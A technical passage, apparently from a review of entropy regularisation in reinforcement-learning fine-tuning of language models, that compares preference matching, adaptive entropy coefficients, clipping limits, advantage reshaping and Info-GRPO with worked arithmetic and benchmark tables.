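Matching the odds between individual responses also doesn't guarantee that the policy reflects how annotators' opinions are split. If annotators like coffee and tea equally, but there are 1,000 ways to recommend coffee and 10 to recommend tea, a policy that gives every response equal probability recommends coffee 99% of the time. On a factual question, annotators who choose the wrong answer 10% of the time would teach the policy to give it 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues avoid this second problem by asking for matching only on prompts without a single correct answer.

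#### The plain form and the conditional form

With a coefficient of 1, the plain objective failed as the arithmetic on bad tokens predicts. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable its text is token by token, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 with a KL penalty. Llama-2-7B was less affected, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48, but one printed response was the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times. Xiao and colleagues point out that nearly all possible responses are meaningless and that the reward model may score them badly. OPT's vocabulary allows about 10^1,203 different responses of 256 tokens.

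The conditional form uses the reference model to decide which responses deserve the entropy bonus:

if π_ref(y|x) ≥ δ: r(x, y) − log π(y|x)

if π_ref(y|x) < δ: r(x, y) − log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Plausible responses get the preference-matching term, and implausible responses get an ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. In the ideal optimum, a plausible response has weight exp(r) and an implausible one has weight π_ref · exp(r).

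In the earlier three-response example, the scores were 2, 1 and 0, and the reference probabilities were 0.3, just under 0.7, and one in a million for the gibberish. With δ = 0.1, the conditional optimum gives the responses probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and one in ten million. The odds between the first two match Bradley-Terry exactly, which they didn't under the KL-penalised optimum, and the gibberish no longer gets 9%.

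#### What the experiments measured

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned both models with PPO on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. To measure success, they sampled two responses to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences within the pair. The table gives this "mismatch" for Llama-2-7B with unscaled rewards.

| Setting | Mismatch | Perplexity | Mean length | Entropy |
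|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 | 0.56 |
| δ = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| δ = 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 | 0.96 |
| KL penalty only | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |

The best threshold cut the mismatch by about 30%. For OPT-1.3B, the paper reports a 41% reduction, from 1.16 to 0.68, but that run multiplied the rewards by 10. With unscaled rewards, which the theory assumes, the reduction was 24%.

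Even the improved policy was far from matching the reward model. Its mismatch of 1.57 is the same as that of a policy certain of a response to which the reward model gives only a 21% chance of being preferred. The metric also compares the policy only with the reward model, so it can't detect whether the policy has reproduced the reward model's mistakes, and nobody judged the quality of the responses.

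The length column shows that responses more than doubled in length, possibly as a side effect of the entropy term. The entropy figures fell, but if they are averages per token, as their size suggests, the entropy summed over a response rose from about 113 nats with the KL penalty to 143 at δ = 0.1 and 218 at δ = 0.5. Xiao and colleagues' objective rewards this sum without normalising it by length, so the policy could have increased its bonus by writing longer responses.

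The thresholds are puzzling. A response of 100 tokens at 0.25 nats each has a probability of about one in 70 billion, so almost no real response passes a threshold of 0.1. The objective would then be an ordinary KL penalty, yet the results clearly differ from those of the KL runs. The code may apply the threshold to each token instead. That could be a sensible method, but the paper's theorem covers only whole responses.

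### Good tokens outside the set, and a set that moves

A restricted bonus does not directly help a good token outside the set. Suppose two wrong first tokens for a solution have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.035, and the right one has 0.005. TRE-P keeps only the wrong tokens, since their combined probability exceeds 99%, and so does TRE-K. The bonus then moves probability from one wrong token to the other. An ordinary entropy term would also raise the right token's logit, with a gradient of 0.026 per unit of α.

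The restriction gives up useful help only for tokens that are unlikely but still have a realistic chance of being sampled. If the right opening had a probability of one in a million, the ordinary entropy term would hardly help either, because its pull would be about 0.00001. In both cases, progress depends on sampling the token. At a probability of 0.005, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of 16 responses uses it.

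Shen's synthetic task suggests that the restricted term can help even when the optimal action starts outside the set. The term helped when there was a single optimal action, which initially had only about a 4% chance of being among the top 300 actions the term covered. It may have worked by keeping the policy from settling on a mediocre action before sampling the best one.

A more serious problem is that AEnt, TRE and SIREN all use the current policy to decide which tokens are plausible, so the set changes as the policy drifts. If 2% of the probability shifts to the tail and spreads evenly, TRE-P has to include about 76,000 tail tokens to cover 99% of the total, and its bonus becomes almost an ordinary entropy term. The scaling factor also drops to 1.06 at that point, which weakens the bonus's effect. TRE-K avoids this failure because its set can't grow.

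With a learned reward model, policy drift can corrupt the set of plausible outputs even without noise. Once the policy has learned an exploit, the exploit's wording counts as plausible by definition, and the entropy bonus rewards variations on it. None of the three token-level methods pulls the policy back towards ordinary text, so in RLHF they also need a KL penalty.

Using the reference model to choose the plausible tokens, as the conditional objective does for responses, would keep the set from depending on the policy's weights. This requires the reference model's full next-token distribution, whereas a KL penalty often needs only the probability of the sampled token. It also protects less in the middle of a bad response than at the start. After ten repetitions of a phrase, a reference model will usually predict an eleventh, so continuing a text can count as plausible even if the reference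 model would never have started it.

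## Fixes that adjust the entropy term's strength or replace it

Even a restricted entropy term needs a coefficient, α, and the right value changes as the policy learns. The training code can adjust α automatically or keep a KL penalty alongside the entropy term. Several other methods drop the term and slow the fall in entropy by other means.

### A coefficient that follows a target entropy

The idea comes from soft actor-critic. In a later version of that method, the user chooses a target entropy instead of α, and the algorithm maximises reward on the condition that entropy doesn't fall below the target. The coefficient then acts as a price for falling short:

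α ← max(0, α + κ · (H_target − H))

If entropy is far below the target, α rises quickly. If the reward alone keeps entropy above the target, α falls to zero.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, adapted this for Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models. They found a constant α hard to choose in advance because its effect depended on the training data as well as its value. Their rule keeps a stored coefficient c, which starts at zero, and changes it by a fixed step:

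```
alpha = c if H <= target, otherwise 0
if H < target:  c = c + delta
if H > target:  c = c - delta
```

They used a target of 0.2 nats per token and a step of 0.005.

The stored coefficient c can overshoot because it keeps growing while entropy is below the target, even if entropy is already recovering. After 20 steps below the target, c is 0.1, ten times the constant that caused an entropy explosion in Cui and colleagues' tests. Once entropy passes the 0.2 target, the bonus switches off, but c falls by only 0.005 per step. If entropy dips below the target again four steps later, the bonus returns at 0.08. The policy can therefore get bursts of a large bonus when a small, steady one would have been enough. AEnt's rule, by contrast, takes smaller steps near its target band and caps its coefficient α.

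The printed rule also needs a floor of zero on c. Without one, c falls to −0.2 if entropy starts above the target and stays there for 40 steps. When entropy then drops below the target, α is negative, so the term pushes entropy down for the next 40 steps when it should be raising it. He and colleagues say elsewhere that the coefficient is never negative, which requires this floor.

A policy can also meet a target for mean entropy with pure noise, whatever the step size. The earlier example policy, which spread 1.3% of its probability over the tail, had 0.22 nats of entropy, enough to meet the target of 0.2.

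During training, the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B generally stayed at or above 0.2, and its score on AIME24 rose steadily. The recipe also lengthened the token budget in stages and discarded groups in which every response got the same reward. These changes may explain some of the improvement. He et al. report that adjusting the entropy coefficient slowed the fall in entropy and improved test scores in their ablations, though entropy still fell faster than with one update per batch.

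*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* gives a cleaner test, with three runs per setting. Its controller doubles the entropy coefficient when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is higher. If the coefficient gets small enough, its sign flips and the term lowers entropy. On AppWorld's normal test tasks, adding this adaptive bonus to GRPO raised completion from 46% to 48% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 71% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The standard deviations were 1 to 3 points, so the gains are modest at best.

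### Keeping the reference model as well

He and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their recipe. In the second stage of training, a penalty with β = 0.001 had pulled the policy back to the reference model, and the AIME24 score barely improved. With a checker they could afford to do this, but with a learned reward model the KL penalty also protects against over-optimisation. One compromise is to use both terms:

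maximise E[r(y)] + α · H(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Writing out the entropy and the KL divergence gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − (α + β) log π(y)]

This has the same form as the maximum-entropy objective, with r + β log π_ref as the reward and α + β as the coefficient. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β))

This is also SEE-DPO's optimum. The exponent on π_ref falls from 1 towards 0 as α grows.

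For a language model, even a moderate reduction in the exponent can be dangerous. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of about 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to three plausible tokens, and one in a billion to each of 152,000 tail tokens. The table shows the tail's total probability at the optimum when every token earns the same reward.

| α | Exponent on π_ref | Tail's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.015% |
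| β/9 | 0.9 | 0.12% |
| β/4 | 0.8 | 0.9% |
| 0.43β | 0.7 | 6% |
| β | 0.5 | 78% |

Even a 0.12% chance of sampling a tail token at each step adds up in a long response. Over 500 steps, 44% of responses would contain at least one tail token, compared with 7% under the reference model.

The reward can correct this only while the exponent stays near 1. If α + β = 0.1 and a tail token anywhere in the 500 tokens lowers the response's reward by 1, the penalty divides the total weight of responses with tail tokens by e^10, or about 22,000. At an exponent of 0.9, that leaves them with almost no weight. At 0.5, they start with e^748 times the weight of responses without tail tokens, so dividing by e^10 makes no practical difference. With a typical β of 0.05, an exponent of 0.9 means an α of about 0.0056, applied to entropy summed over the response.

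#### Separate weights for diversity and plausibility

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give separate weights to the KL penalty's two parts, the entropy bonus and the reference-model term, in a method called Soft Preference Learning. (Their α is the total weight on entropy, α + β in the notation used here.) The optimum is the one just derived, and they describe it as the KL-penalised optimum at a higher temperature:

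π* ∝ π_KL^(1/t), where t = (α + β)/β

This "global" temperature applies to whole responses, so it preserves their order from most to least likely. Ordinary temperature sampling flattens each next-token distribution separately, which can change that order.

Slocum and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues in their work on preference matching, want to stop training from erasing minority views. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model is neutral, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 makes the preferred answer about a million times as likely as the other. Raising the total weight on entropy to 0.5 reduces the ratio to 16 to 1, and a weight of 1 reduces it to 4 to 1, which matches the population. But reaching a weight of 1 with β = 0.05 requires an exponent of 0.05 on the reference model's probabilities, at which the tail in the example above holds more than 99.99% of the probability.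 Keeping the exponent at 0.9 would require a β of 0.9, and Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. They found that their method worked best between the ordinary KL penalty and full proportional representation.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preference pairs with this loss, in the notation used here:

−log σ((α + β) · log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β · log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)))

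They report more varied output, better calibration, and higher accuracy on hard mathematics problems when the model is allowed many attempts. In a test with 100 short stories about a doctor, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.4 produced many non-words. Their model's stories at a global temperature of 2 were similarly varied, with much less damage to the text.

A global temperature of 2 means α = β and an exponent of 0.5, a setting where the worked example predicts mostly noise. The stories probably stayed readable because the model learned from fixed pairs. As with SimPO, this training doesn't reward the policy for producing rare text of its own. Slocum and colleagues give the reinforcement-learning objective but don't train with it in these experiments, so the result doesn't show that the same weights are safe in online training.

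The pair loss also has a length effect that DPO lacks. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, their log-probabilities cancel in DPO, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. They don't cancel in Slocum and colleagues' loss. In the earlier pair, the chosen response has 100 tokens and is 60 nats more likely than the 200-token rejected one. With α = β = 0.05, the loss starts at 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair. If the labels are swapped, the loss starts at 3.05 and training pushes the model strongly towards the longer response.

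### Holding entropy up without a bonus

#### Clipping limits

Under a symmetric 20% clipping limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. A token at 0.90 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens, and DAPO's higher limit of 28% lets them rise further. Xu and colleagues checked this by estimating how each clipped token would have changed entropy. They found that most tokens stopped at the upper limit would have raised entropy, while most stopped at the lower limit would have lowered it. Mistral adopted a higher upper limit after its entropy bonus failed.

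*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proves that if every token's probability stays within the clipping limits, one batch can raise entropy by at most 28%. That still allows a 139-fold rise over 20 batches, so the higher limit can't prevent entropy from exploding. The paper's method, ADAPO, therefore moves the upper limit between 20% and 32%. It raises the limit by a twentieth of its value when entropy is below its starting level and lowers it by the same fraction when entropy is above that level. Clipping has an effect only when the code makes several updates per batch.

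#### Selected tokens

Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov and KL-Cov act on the few tokens that lower entropy most, those whose probability and advantage are both well above average or both well below. Clip-Cov picks some of them at random and removes their gradient. KL-Cov takes the most extreme ones and penalises changes from the policy that generated the batch. With the settings that Hu and colleagues list, Clip-Cov would clip about 200 tokens in a batch of a million, and KL-Cov would penalise about 2,000.

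Xu and colleagues compared Clip-Cov and KL-Cov with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Over six mathematics benchmarks, Clip-Cov averaged 50.7%, KL-Cov 50.5%, the higher clipping limit 49.8% and GRPO 45.5%. An ordinary entropy bonus with α = 0.01 averaged 47.8%, but the model's entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps. On AIME24, the model trained with the bonus solved 50.1% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 59.8% for GRPO, so the extra entropy didn't produce more useful variety.

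#### Advantages

Wu and colleagues' method subtracts a quantile of the group's rewards, such as the value that 40% of them don't exceed, from each reward instead of subtracting the mean. If 2 of 16 responses succeed, this baseline is 0, so the failures get an advantage of zero and only the successes change the policy. If 14 succeed, the baseline is 1 and only the failures change the policy. The method kept entropy from surging and improved accuracy in their training runs.

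REPO, from *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, has two versions. REPO-D is the memory-saving entropy bonus described earlier, so it does pay for entropy. REPO-R, which the experiments use, rescales each token's advantage:

A · (1 − ζ log p) for successes, and A · (1 + ζ log p) for failures

With ζ = 0.05, REPO-R multiplies the advantage of a token with a probability of 0.01 by 1.23 in a successful response and by 0.77 in a failed one. Unlike an entropy bonus, it has no effect in groups where every response gets the same reward, because the advantages are all zero. However, it risks reinforcing stray tokens too strongly. If a response succeeds despite a tail token with a log-probability of −21, the update reinforces that token about twice as strongly as usual.

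The next table gives the paper's average scores over three runs. The models are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

| Method | AppWorld, 8B | AppWorld, 32B | AIME24, 8B | AIME24, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | 67% | 45% | 51% |
| DAPO | 51% | 73% | 43% | 43% |
| ADAPO | 53% | 78% | 43% | 46% |
| REPO-R | 49% | 73% | 45% | 49% |
| RLOO, one update per batch | 53% | 77% | 47% | 53% |

Maintaining entropy helped on AppWorld but not on AIME24, where the higher clipping limit lowered the larger model's score by 8 points. In that setting, entropy rose by 40% with GRPO, so there was no collapse to prevent, and by 519% with DAPO.

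RLOO had no entropy control, yet it matched or beat every other method in the table on three of the four tests. Critics usually object that making one update per batch is slow, because the system that generates responses has to wait for each update.

Preserving entropy may matter more if training continues on a new task. 8B models trained on one of the two tasks were then trained further on the other. Those first trained with GRPO did much worse in this second stage than those first trained with REPO-R or DAPO.

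#### Balancing the updates

Xu and colleagues' on-policy entropy flow optimisation (OPEFO) estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. It then scales entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and entropy-lowering updates by 1 − λ, choosing λ so that the total increase and decrease cancel. If the updates in a batch would raise entropy by 4 units and lower it by 6, λ is 0.2 and both totals become 4.8.

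OPEFO averaged 52.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and kept entropy steady. GRPO with one update per batch and a learning rate scaled to match reached 50.1%, even though its entropy collapsed to nearly zero. These two changes to GRPO therefore achieved about two thirds of OPEFO's gain over ordinary GRPO without preventing collapse.

The remaining 2.3 points are hard to explain. Xu and colleagues report an average λ of 0.001 over training, which changes a typical update by 0.1%. That may be enough to cancel a small, persistent drift in entropy, but it seems too little to improve reasoning directly. They say that fixing λ at 0.001 also helped, but they compare it with ordinary GRPO, which scored 45.5%. The fixed version scored 49.8%, no better than GRPO with one update per batch. Repeated training runs would show how much of OPEFO's lead is noise.

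### Moving diversity from tokens to whole responses

Hu and colleagues want the model to try different approaches to a problem while staying confident within each one. Their method, Info-GRPO, generates 8 responses to the original prompt and 8 to the same prompt with a line such as "Choosing random seed 7" added, where the number is between 1 and 10. It judges all 16 together and adds this to the GRPO objective:

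0.005 · (0.5 · H(without seed) − H(with seed))

The term rewards entropy on the original prompts and penalizes it twice as strongly on the seeded ones. After training, users prompt the model without a seed.

The motivation is mutual information, which measures how much the seed reveals about the response:

I(y; z) = H(y) − H(y given z)

If each of ten equally likely seeds always leads to a different solution, the entropy of the solution is log 10, or 2.3 nats, when the seed is unknown and zero when it is known. The mutual information between seed and solution is the difference, 2.3 nats. If all the seeds lead to the same solution, the mutual information is zero.

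Info-GRPO's actual term doesn't directly require responses to differ between seeds. It measures H(y) on unseeded prompts instead of averaging over the seeded ones, so a model could satisfy it by giving varied answers to unseeded prompts and the same confident answer for every seed. Hu and colleagues did find, however, that responses differed more between seeds than within one.

The ablations don show whether Info-GRPO's gain comes from the variety of seeds or from penalising entropy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding seeds without the entropy term lowered the average from 45.04% to 42.23%, while full Info-GRPO reached 49.05%, so the term matters. But its net effect is to penalise entropy, which fell faster than under plain GRPO. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the control that would separate the two explanations, which would use the same seed for every prompt.

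The weight on the bonus also has to stay low. Raising it from 0.5 to 1, the value at which the formula is closest to mutual information, made training unstable and lowered a reasoning model's AIME24 score from 62.08% to 52.50%.

### How the methods compare in one retrained test

Hu and colleagues retrained several of these methods. Each figure below is the average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem. A dash marks a combination they didn't report.

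| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.22% | 45.04% | 62.45% |
| DAPO | 38.72% | 46.79% | 63.30% |
| Clip-Cov | 39.34% | – | – |
| KL-Cov | 39.32% | – | – |
| Skywork-OR1 | 40.43% | 47.95% | 63.48% |
| Info-GRPO | 41.42% | 49.05% | 65.99% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, no method clearly improved on plain GRPO. Info-GRPO was ahead by 0.2 points, and the others scored lower. Hu and colleagues suggest that variety helps only if the model can already produce sound solutions. On AIME25, Info-GRPO produced the most diverse responses of any method with this model, but it solved 8.75% of the problems, compared with 10.83% for GRPO.

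The table is a useful check because the researchers who ran the comparison had no stake in DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov or Skywork-OR1. But they did develop Info-GRPO, which came first, and they trained each method only once per model. They also ran Clip-Cov and KL-Cov with the official settings, which meant half the learning rate and 8 responses per prompt instead of 16. That could explain part of the contrast with Xu and colleagues' results, where both methods beat GRPO by about 5 points on a different model. Xu and colleagues' own method also came first in their paper.

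### Tests with a learned reward model

Very little of this evidence comes from RLHF in the strict sense. Xu and colleagues, He and colleagues, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* all used tasks with answers that a program can check. Hu and colleagues chose mathematics and code to avoid reward models that a policy could exploit.

Huang and colleagues ran the only test of KL-Cov with a learned reward model. Their experiment used general instructions and had no independent judge. SEE-DPO combined an entropy term and a KL penalty with a learned reward, but for images. Slocum and colleagues used human preferences about text, but no online reinforcement learning.

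Some of these methods could make over-optimisation worse. A higher clipping limit and REPO-R both let rare, high-scoring responses gain probability faster. Such a response is usually a correct solution the model seldom finds if a checker scored it, but it may be an exploit if the score came from a learned reward model. Neither method pulls the policy back towards the reference model. An RLHF run that uses either one still needs a KL penalty and an independent measure of quality.
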